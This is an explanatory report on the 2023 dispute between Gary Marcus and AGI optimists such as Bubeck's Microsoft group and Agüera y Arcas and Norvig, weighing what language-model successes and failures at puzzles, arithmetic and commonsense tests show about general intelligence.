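# Do failures at games and puzzles show that language models are far from general intelligence? Gary Marcus and the AGI optimists in 2023

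## Background: language models, benchmarks and the people in the dispute

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People use these models to answer questions, write and reason in text. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and researchers disagreed about how close it and other models of the time were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broad, human-like competence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed to failures at chess, counting, arithmetic and simple puzzles, and thought AGI was a long way off. Others pointed to new tasks that the models handled, and to failures that disappeared when someone reworded the question. Researchers also disagreed about where the threshold for AGI lies.

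### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The user's text is called the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

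Training sets the probabilities. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts it, position by position, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training lowers the quantity

−[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each P is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. Truth does not enter into the formula, and neither does usefulness to a reader. A model does well by it if it gives high probability to whatever people tend to write. GPT-4 began in this way too. Marcus, in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023), reproduced the passage in which OpenAI describes a model first trained to predict the next token in a document and then adjusted with human feedback.

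### Completion models and chat models

This first stage of training produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it gets. GPT-3, from 2020, was one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, began its reply with "People went to the moon".

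OpenAI trained GPT-3 further in three steps. First, people working for the company wrote examples of good answers, and it trained GPT-3 on them. Next, the workers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

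OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. It argued that the extra stage used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first, too little to teach the model much that was new. But a small amount of training can still teach something. The extra stage could also make a model worse at some academic language tasks, though OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing some of the original training text back in.

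A chat model gets the same kind of further training, aimed at replying in a conversation. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A completion model takes a free-form string of text as input, while a chat model takes a list of messages. The software still turns those messages into a sequence of tokens, as OpenAI explained when it opened ChatGPT's model to programmers. The input format matters when designing a test, because a completion model given the first half of a document can continue it, while a chat model receives the same text as a message and tends to reply to it.

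### How a test score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score can overstate or understate a model's ability.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can make a benchmark score too high. Exam papers and puzzle collections are on the internet, often with solutions, and a model trained on a solution may reproduce it without being able to work it out. Outsiders can hardly check for this when the developer keeps the data secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Marcus had raised the worry earlier about his own test questions. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he passed on a reader's suggestion that OpenAI might have added specific published examples to the training set, and conceded that nobody outside the company could tell. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had put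 Marcus's old questions to a newer model, had tried a similar question of his own alongside each one to guard against this, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand. His check could not rule out that the model had been trained on many similar questions.

Preparation for a test can inflate a score even when no question has leaked. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), although they were arguing that AGI had arrived. When a person passes a law or medical exam, we assume they can do a range of related work. We can't assume the same of a model that developers have tuned narrowly to the types of question on the exam, as they often do.

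A poor prompt or format can make a score too low. Alexander gave an example in *My Bet* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In one of Marcus's prompts, someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and the text ends with "My keys are now". The newer version of GPT-3 continued "in my purse", which is a mistake if the task is to track the keys. Alexander replied that people who say "now" in such a story usually mean that the keys have moved. When he rewrote the prompt as a general statement, the model wrote that the keys would be gone the next morning. When he rewrote it as a plain question with a space for the answer, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

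The first wording had asked for a likely story and the last asked for a fact. But the last version was also shorter and simpler than Marcus's original, and Alexander stopped rewording once the model answered correctly. One success on the third attempt shows that the first result understated what the model could do, but it is little evidence of how often the model would get such questions right.

Researchers distinguish a model's capability (what it can do under suitable conditions) from its performance (what it did in one test). Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, such as rewording the prompt, giving worked examples, allowing retries or providing tools. For each failure Marcus reported and each success his opponents reported, it is an open question whether the model could do more or less than the result suggests.

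### The models, from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Completion model with about 1.5 billion parameters |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Completion model with 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Chat model, open to the general public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Stronger chat model, size undisclosed |
| September 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion model trained to follow instructions |
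| From late 2024 | o1 and other reasoning models | Models trained to reason at length before answering |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's newest flagship model |

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct matters later in this report because it played chess in a way that surprised both sides. By mid-2023 OpenAI was moving its customers to chat models, which accounted for 97% of programmers' use of its GPT models, according to *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023). It offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement for older completion models that it was about to retire, and had no plans to release more completion models. Willison (2023), in *LLM 0.11*, pointed out that completion models can return up to five alternatives for each token, with their scores, which lets a tester see what else the model might have written. A *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's community forum gives 28 September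 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Their developers use reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more successful. None of these models existed in 2023. The newest model in the table, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, according to the release tracker endoflife.date.

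### Gary Marcus

Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn. He was a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University for many years, and he founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. His early research on language examined why children say "goed" for "went" and how seven-month-old infants pick up an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up speech. According to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017), he complained at a seminar that year that machine learning is biased towards treating everything as learned and nothing as innate.

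A 1997 experiment by Marcus contains much of what he has argued since. He trained small neural networks on a very simple rule, f(x) = x, in which the output is the same number as the input. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one digit per input unit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned those and handled even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on odd numbers, where a person would see at once that the rule applies to every digit. Given 1111 (15), a network would output 1110 (14). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never had to produce a 1, and the training did not transfer to it what the other units had learned about copying.

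Marcus returned to this result in *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of training neural networks with many layers, a technique that language models also use. He argued that such networks interpolate well between examples like those they were trained on but break down outside that range. Most of his ten concerns follow from this claim, including the need for vast amounts of data, weak transfer to new situations and errors caused by small changes to the input. He cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage reduced average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

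The networks of 1997 had at most three layers, and a model trained on much of the public internet has far less left outside its training range. Judging how far the lesson applies to GPT-4 therefore requires evidence about GPT-4 itself. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, which he called one tool among many, and combine it with symbol manipulation, the method of ordinary computer programs. In algebra, for example, if x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x = 14, and the same procedure works for any value of y, including one nobody has tried before. Marcus acknowledged that systems built on symbols alone had done badly at recognising images and speech, so he argued for hybrids.

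By *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus was writing about language models. He gave GPT-2 the beginning of a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and the model gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Marcus observed that it had supplied a number where one belonged without keeping track of the frogs. He concluded that it lacked what researchers now call a world model, an internal representation of a situation that a system keeps up to date and uses. He wrote that systems without one "will forever resemble GPT-2", right in some cases and unreliable in others that look much the same.

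His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022 and argued against the belief that larger networks and more data would be enough. OpenAI researchers had found that language models improve at predicting text in a regular way as they grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the regularity was an observation that might stop holding, unlike a law of physics. To support the case for symbolic methods, he cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entry by three to one.

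He also counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a success for hybrids because it combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. This definition is so broad that a language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic would seem to qualify too, and a later success by such a model could count as evidence for or against Marcus's view.

Marcus thinks AGI is possible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022), he wrote that machines "may someday be as smart as people and perhaps even smarter", but that general-purpose, human-level AI was "likely decades away". In 2012 he had summed up his doubt about the route to AGI with the line "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", which he repeated in his slides *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*.

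### The optimists

Marcus's opponents were optimistic about how close AGI was, though not necessarily about whether it would be good, and their views differed. Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, who worked with GPT-4 before its release, saw "sparks" of AGI in it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further, holding that the leading models of 2023 already were AGI, despite their flaws. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a paper on how to define and measure AGI, lists these as separate positions.

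Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where he founded a research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford and a former director of research at Google. Marcus had cited Norvig with approval in the *Nautilus* essay for observing that a company with enough records of how users correct their own typing can build a spell-checker without writing any spelling rules. Marcus answered that real spell-checkers use both such records and written rules.

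Alexander fits the label least well. He has no background in AI research, and he never held that AGI had arrived. He argued that Marcus kept publishing lists of things a model could not do and the next model did most of them, so the lists were poor evidence of a permanent limit. In a 2022 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he called himself "close to 50-50" on whether larger networks of the same kind would reach human-level reasoning. He suspected that the human brain also builds its world model from layers of pattern-matching. If so, a large enough network might develop one without anyone designing it in.

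He gave a 90% chance that the first system most people agree to call AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that this will also happen without a shift to the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommends, and a 40% chance to the boldest version, in which no further change of paradigm is needed beyond such things as sensors and longer inputs.

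## What the two sides claimed in 2023 and what each counted as evidence

The argument about GPT-4 ran from March to October 2023 in a handful of texts. The optimists' main texts were a research paper from Microsoft and a magazine essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Marcus answered the paper within about a day and the essay within about a week.

### The Sparks paper

In March 2023, Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, described their early experiments with GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could handle new tasks in fields as different as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, at a level "strikingly close to human-level performance". They concluded that, given its breadth and depth, GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, as Fox Business reported in *Microsoft researchers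 say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*.

Bubeck's group chose not to rely on benchmarks. They did not have the full details of GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it included every published benchmark or something similar. Benchmarks also fix the type of question in advance, and the group wanted to find out how far the model's abilities extended. So they invented their own tasks and judged the answers themselves, an approach they compared to psychology.

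In one task, the Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would be stable. GPT-4 proposed spacing the eggs out in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top to make a flat base for the next layer. In another task, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and it did. The repair is more informative than the original drawing because a model could have copied a drawing program from its training data, but to repair a damaged one it had to work out which part of the animal was missing and where that part belonged. According to a New York Times article that ran in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, one of the group's first requests was for a rhyming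 proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the result left Bubeck wondering what he was talking to.

Bubeck and his colleagues also reported failures. They gave GPT-4 sums of the form a × b + c × d, with single-digit numbers, and when it answered straight away it was right only 58% of the time. For 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92, it gave 88. It did far better when they asked it to write out the steps. They also asked for a short poem whose last line used the words of its first line in reverse order, with both lines grammatical. GPT-4 reversed the words but produced nonsense, because it had written the first line without accounting for how it would read backwards. The group attributed such failures to the way a language model produces one token after another, with no chance to plan ahead or revise. MediaPost's *Microsoft Research Suggests AI Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* lists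 other weaknesses, including that GPT-4 made up facts and had trouble telling when it was guessing.

Inventing new tasks gave some protection against memorised answers, but there was no scoring rule, so the people who thought of each question judged the answers by their own taste. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the group itself had called its approach subjective and informal in the introduction. Outsiders also could not repeat the experiments. The group had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft considered the public version less powerful, Khaleej Times reported. Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, told the same reporter that the impressive behaviour was "not always consistent".

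### Marcus's replies in March

When OpenAI released GPT-4, shortly before the Sparks paper, Marcus called it amazing and a failure in the same sentence. It did astonishingly well on admission tests for law and graduate schools, and companies were already building it into products. But it still made things up, and users still could not tell which problems it would get right. He judged it only "quantitatively" better than its predecessors, with more or less the same limits.

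The difficulty with this argument is that a weakness can persist but become rare enough for people to rely on the system. A model that invents one citation in three and a model that invents one in ten thousand have the same weakness, but a lawyer could work with only the second. Models could therefore have the same sorts of weaknesses as before whether progress was slow or fast.

Marcus's answer to Bubeck's group, *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?*, repeated that GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were qualitatively the same as before and added that the group itself admitted that planning on complex tasks remained unsolved. Marcus also thought the phrase "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI was too loose to be wrong, since someone could say it of a pocket calculator or Siri. But he spent most of the piece on disclosure. The group's central claim was that GPT-4 could generalise,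 which means handling cases unlike those in its training. To check this, a tester must know what was in the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, had pointed out to him that OpenAI had also begun to add users' experiments to its training data, so a question that was new when a researcher typed it in might not be new to the next version.

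Marcus went too far in concluding that nobody could test the claim with serious scrutiny. A researcher can write a question that has never appeared anywhere, put it to the model once and see what happens, and Bubeck's group had tried to do roughly this. The exact eggs-and-laptop puzzle was probably new. But the training data was secret, so outsiders could not tell how many other stacking puzzles it contained or how closely they resembled this one.

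### Melanie Mitchell tries a variant

One way to get round the secrecy is to change a question that the model has answered well and see whether it still succeeds. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, did this in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), a column published in *Science* that July. She gave GPT-4 a variant of a physical-reasoning test that the Microsoft researchers had offered as evidence of general intelligence, and found that the model "failed badly". A professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a business-school exam question, but when Mitchell asked it about the same concept in different words, its reply was incoherent.

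Mitchell gave two reasons why we can infer less from a model passing a test than from a person passing it. We assume that a person has not memorised a vast store of similar questions, and that someone who can answer one question can answer another much like it. Neither assumption was safe for GPT-4. Against the first, she cited critics who had found that GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before 2021, when most of its training data ended, than on later ones. Her evidence against the second came from her own variants of test questions.

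These were single trials, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would have failed. The comparison with Microsoft's result is also imperfect, because Mitchell had only the public model and Bubeck's group had used an earlier version. Still, she showed that one good answer to a stacking question was weak evidence that the model understood stacking. She concluded that the available evidence made it hard to say whether AI systems matched human intelligence or soon would, and she did not claim that the failures showed AGI was remote. She asked for tests with many systematic variations of each item, like those psychologists use with children.

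### Shane Legg and the height of the bar

In the second half of August the argument turned to what AGI should mean. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped to coin the term, wrote on X that AGI was "not too far off". He meant a machine that does better than a typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". He added that some people now wanted a definition so strict that most humans would not meet it, and that this showed how much progress there had been. Marcus replied in a post called *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. The post is undated, but Marcus's *Sitemap* for 2023 lists it directly after his post on self-driving cars, which had reader comments by 19 August.

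In part of his reply, Marcus accepted Legg's standard but denied that machines were near it. He listed things that ordinary people do but that he doubted any system could do: cope with unusual situations on the road, answer questions about a film they have just watched, summarise a text without inventing anything, and learn the rules of a game such as chess from a modest amount of instruction and then stick to them.

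Marcus also rejected the standard. He wrote that people are bad at arithmetic with long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator because it was better than the average human. We expect a calculator to be right every time, and he expected the same of AGI. He said he had proposed a definition in 2022 that required AGI to be at least as reliable as a human, and that Legg had not objected then. He thought Legg's new definition lowered the bar, like moving a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

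If GPT-4 gets a long multiplication wrong, that hardly matters by Legg's standard, since a typical person would probably get it wrong too without paper. By Marcus's standard it matters a good deal. But the calculator is an odd model for general intelligence. We demand perfect arithmetic from it because it does nothing else, and we don't think a historian less intelligent for needing a pencil. Marcus made a better point later in the same post, where he wrote that an AGI should decline to do what it can't do and have "the wisdom to know the difference". A historian knows when to use a pencil, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 would often give a wrong product as confidently as a right one.

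Legg has kept to roughly the same standard, which he now calls "minimal AGI". He defines it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Full AGI", which covers exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

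### "Already here": the *Noema* essay

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay in the magazine *Noema* that October. They contrasted the new models with narrow systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that dealt only with bacterial infections. They argued that the new models were general in five respects. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online. They could perform many kinds of task, from translation to customer support. They could work with images as well as text, and in principle any other kind of input. They handled dozens of languages. Users could also instruct them to attempt a new task, without further training, by describing it or giving a few examples in the prompt.

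Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave the most weight to the fifth, the ability to take instructions. An engineer who builds a narrow system decides in advance what it is for, while a model that takes instructions can do things its designers never thought of. They concluded that the leading models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language with measurable results.

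Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig acknowledged the models' mistakes in the first paragraph of "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", which mentions invented court cases and errors in simple arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later machines far surpassed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but historians still call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run instructions with loops and conditions, which its predecessors could not. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that generality had come first in AI too, and that reliability would follow. They argued that fixing every flaw, including those that humans share, would mean building a superintelligence.

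The comparison fails in an important respect, because ENIAC's generality followed from its design. Anyone who understood loops and conditional instructions could work out in advance that the machine would run a program correctly, as long as its parts kept working and the problem fitted in memory. Nobody could do this for GPT-4. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited a mathematical result that neural networks stacked in the right way can perform the same calculations as any computer program, but a result about what some network could do is little evidence of what a particular network learned from its training. The evidence for GPT-4's generality was a long list of tasks it had done well, and such a list can have gaps.

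In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive criticism is that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, for instance with explicit symbols. They rejected this kind because they thought a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should improve the test. An empirical criticism is that a system built in a given way will not work, which they thought could be settled by trying it. They wrote, "If a system can pass a well-constructed test, it automatically defeats the criticism".

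The rule is a sound reply to someone who predicts failure. If Marcus holds that a network without built-in symbols cannot keep track of frogs on a log, and one then does so over many varied stories, he was wrong about that task. But the rule applies only to "well-constructed" tests, and Mitchell's variants are a reason to doubt that the tests of 2023 were well constructed. The rule also covers only passes. If a pass defeats a criticism, a failure on an equally good test should support it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted that critics who devised such tests were "doing useful work", then advised them to wait a few weeks before calling AI hype, since a newer model would probably pass. A forecast about the next model is not evidence that the present one is already general.

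### Marcus and Davis answer

Marcus and Davis replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They began with reliability, which the older definitions of AGI had included. They wrote that current models could not count, do five-digit multiplication, reliably generalise about kinship or even reliably follow the rules of chess, although the training data presumably contained explanations of all these. Family relations had interested critics that autumn because someone who learns that Mary is John's mother also learns that John is Mary's child, whereas a model might produce one statement without the other.

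Marcus and Davis then turned to the sentence about "pretty much any information task". Their list is strongest here, because a few ordinary counterexamples are good evidence against a claim about nearly all tasks. Their examples included checking whether a claim is true, cross-examining a hostile witness and reading a whole book with understanding. They added that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at five-digit multiplication than a language model.

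The failures are much weaker evidence for Marcus and Davis's claim about how far away AGI was. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Marcus and Davis reasonably answered that nobody can know which parts matter most before someone has built the whole: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route." But a sentence later they judged it likely that AGI was still at least a few paradigm shifts away, which is hard to estimate if nobody knows the route. They supported the estimate by pointing to weak planning and made-up facts, which strongly suggested to them that some key ingredients had yet to be invented. That is a hypothesis about what caused the failures. More training, different prompting or a new method might each have removed them, and nobody could tell which from the list of failures alone.

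Two of their other arguments were about generality. They wrote that a technology often has uses its inventors did not intend. Graphics chips made for video games, for example, proved useful for training neural networks, but nobody calls the chips intelligent. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers AGI from unplanned uses alone, although a chip needs a programmer for each new use, while GPT-4 needed only a sentence of instructions. They also observed that people working on robotics, planning and game playing made little use of language models, and asked why that would be so if the models were AGI. This is weak evidence, because people are generally intelligent and still use specialized tools such as calculators.

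Not all the optimists agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Marcus and Davis asked Legg on X whether he accepted the essay's argument, and reported that he also thought it lowered the bar. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, both critics of the AI industry, made a similar complaint about moving goalposts in their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023).

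### Five-digit multiplication: "can" and "reliably"

Multiplication is the easiest failure on Marcus and Davis's list to check, because every answer is either right or wrong and a computer can generate unlimited new problems. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports a hundred trials of GPT-4 at each combination of number lengths, prompted with only the question. *Seq-VCR* (2024) gives figures for the longer problems when the prompt included five worked examples and the model wrote out a chain of thought.

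| Digits in each number | GPT-4, plain question | GPT-4, worked examples and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | not given |
| 3 | 60% | not given |
| 4 | 6% | 77% |
| 5 | 0% | 44% |

Nouha Dziri and colleagues had earlier measured almost the same accuracy on plain questions: 59% with three digits, 4% with four and 0% with five. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system using a graph-based method* (2023) cites their results.

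An optimist who says that GPT-4 can multiply three-digit numbers is right, because nobody gets 60 products out of a hundred by luck, and there are far too many such products for the model to have memorised most of them. A sceptic who says that GPT-4 does not multiply them reliably is also right. "Can" means that the success rate is well above zero under some reasonable conditions, and "reliably" means that it is close to 100% under ordinary ones. In much of the 2023 quarrel, one side asserted the first and the other denied the second. An interviewee in *A test of artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* that year, was uneasy about using "knowing" or "understanding" for a system that does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. That unease is about what to call such a system, and the optimist and the sceptic could both accept the percentages.

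GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication also depends on how the question is written, so no single figure measures its ability. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave it three-digit problems and found that it got 46% right when the numbers were in digits, but only 17% when they were in words with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) found that at some lengths even the order of the two numbers changed the accuracy.

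GPT-4's wrong answers were seldom far off. Asked for 10,231 × 48,199, which is 493,123,969, it gave 493,301,869. The first three digits and the last two are correct, and the error is less than 0.04%. This pattern is common because the last digits of a product depend only on the last digits of the numbers, and the first digits follow from their rough size, while the middle ones require adding many partial products and carrying. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had noted in their essay, citing Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, that a test of five-digit arithmetic with no credit for partly correct answers makes ability seem to appear all at once as models grow, although with partial credit it rises gradually. A score of 0% can therefore hide a good deal of progress, though a nearly correct answer is still wrong for someone who needs the exact product.

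In later tests, models' success at multiplication depended largely on how much they could reason before answering. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved ten five-digit problems correctly in each of three rounds. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiplication and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 97.8% with its reasoning at the maximum setting and 14.2% at the minimum. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) found that the best models still could not do five-digit multiplication when they had to answer without writing anything down, though most got more than 90% of three-digit problems right under the same condition.

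Marcus and Davis were therefore right about GPT-4. Even under the more favorable conditions it scored 44%, which is not reliable, and a nine-year-old with pencil and paper might well do better. They had also found a limit on models that answer immediately, and it has persisted through several generations. But models that write out their working overcame it within two years, so the failure was a poor predictor of how soon models would gain the ability.

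### What a success and a failure could each prove

Strictly, a single answer shows only that a model's success rate is above zero if the answer is right, or below 100% if it is wrong. Both sides wanted to draw stronger conclusions from their examples, and some of the examples justified them. Very few possible programs draw a unicorn, so a model is very unlikely to write one by luck, and the main rival explanation is memory. A wrong answer has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have been misled by the wording, had no room to work through the problem, or slipped on something it usually gets right. A single success at a hard, new task is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do than a single failure is of what it can't. Neither helps much in deciding whether to trust the model with a job, which requires counting how often it succeeds.

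The optimists stretched their evidence when they inferred from GPT-4's success at several new tasks that it was competent at almost everything, since they had chosen the tasks themselves. Marcus made a similar stretch when he inferred from particular failures that the approach itself lacked something. An optimist could expect the next model to fix a failure, and Marcus could suspect that a success came from the training data, so each had a reason to find the other's examples unimpressive.

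### Two reasons to distrust benchmarks

Neither side thought that benchmark scores could settle the matter. Marcus thought the scores were too high, partly because test questions had leaked into training data and partly because models could exploit accidental patterns in how people had written the questions. He quoted a 2019 review by researchers at Facebook in support, and Mitchell described a case in which answers containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct, so a system could score well without following the argument. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces one version of this worry to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

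Bubeck's group shared the fear of contamination and also found benchmarks too narrow to show what GPT-4 could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig worried about developers who tune a model to an exam, and about scoring that gives no credit for near misses. The optimists therefore thought benchmarks could overstate or understate a model's ability, and they proposed trying more and stranger tasks. Marcus wanted to see the training data. Mitchell wanted openness and better experiments, and she told MIT Technology Review for *Large language models aren't people* that she doubted a human test means the same thing when a machine takes it.

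### Disclosure and the burden of proof

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that a test should be enough, however a system was built. But they also rested their case on "novel tasks" for which the models had no training, and knowing that a task is novel requires knowing something about the training. Their standard therefore depended on the disclosure it was supposed to make unnecessary. Marcus and Davis also made an assumption about the hidden data when they wrote that it presumably included the rules of chess and the method of multiplication. Their guess is safer, since the internet is full of both. But secrecy also affects how failures should be interpreted, because a model that fails after seeing many clear explanations has a different problem from one that never saw any.

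Mitchell put the burden of proof on those who thought machines were close to human intelligence, citing the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the models had already met the everyday meaning of "general" and "intelligence", so they asked why others were reluctant to agree. They suggested a healthy scepticism about metrics, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep something special for humans, and worry about the economy. Only the first of these reasons concerns the evidence, since a critic with a bad motive may still have a good counterexample.

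"AGI" also had no agreed meaning, so there was no shared standard by which anyone could prove their case. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that AI researchers disagreed even about whether the term was coherent. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google were still proposing a list of human mental abilities to measure machines against, because they thought the discussion lacked empirical grounding. The old positions also survived into 2026, when an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had arrived and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that the essay confused high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

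Marcus and Davis ended their 2023 reply by finding "zero justification" for the claim that current technology had achieved general intelligence. To defend that conclusion, they only had to show that the other side's evidence fell short, and a list of well-chosen failures could do that. The claim that AGI was several paradigm shifts away was about the future, so to defend it they also needed some reason to think those failures would last.

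## Lists of failures, and what happened when newer models were asked again

One way to test whether a failure will last is to ask the next model the same question. Between 2020 and 2023, several people did this with questions that Marcus had published, and the newer models answered most of them correctly. How much that counts against him depends on how he had chosen the questions, and on whether he was predicting that those particular questions would stay hard or that questions of the same kind would.

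### The lists of 2020

Marcus published the earlier list in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He typed the beginning of a sentence and let GPT-2 continue it. When the prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When it described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but it gave the right language for only one of five places that Marcus expected to be rarer in its training data. For Hamburg, it gave "English".

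GPT-2 started with almost no built-in knowledge of language, space or time, so Marcus treated it as a test of whether learning from data could be enough. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed, and called this a "clear sign" that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Alexander later objected, on Astral Codex Ten, that GPT-2 was tiny. He guessed, in what he called an irresponsible estimate, that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many. It is odd to conclude that no such network will ever reason well if a very small one reasons badly and one a hundred times larger reasons somewhat better.

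Marcus and Davis tested the larger network, GPT-3, in August 2020 for MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. One prompt described someone pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top. Marcus and Davis gave six such failures, each for a different kind of reasoning, and concluded that GPT-3 had the same flaws as GPT-2.

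### Choosing which answers to publish

The six failures came from a much longer list, which the article linked to. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis recorded 157 tests and counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They ran most prompts twice, once at a setting that always picks the most likely next token and once with some randomness. For two of the six published failures, GPT-3 had given an acceptable answer at the other setting. One of these answers was that the table would have to be taken apart.

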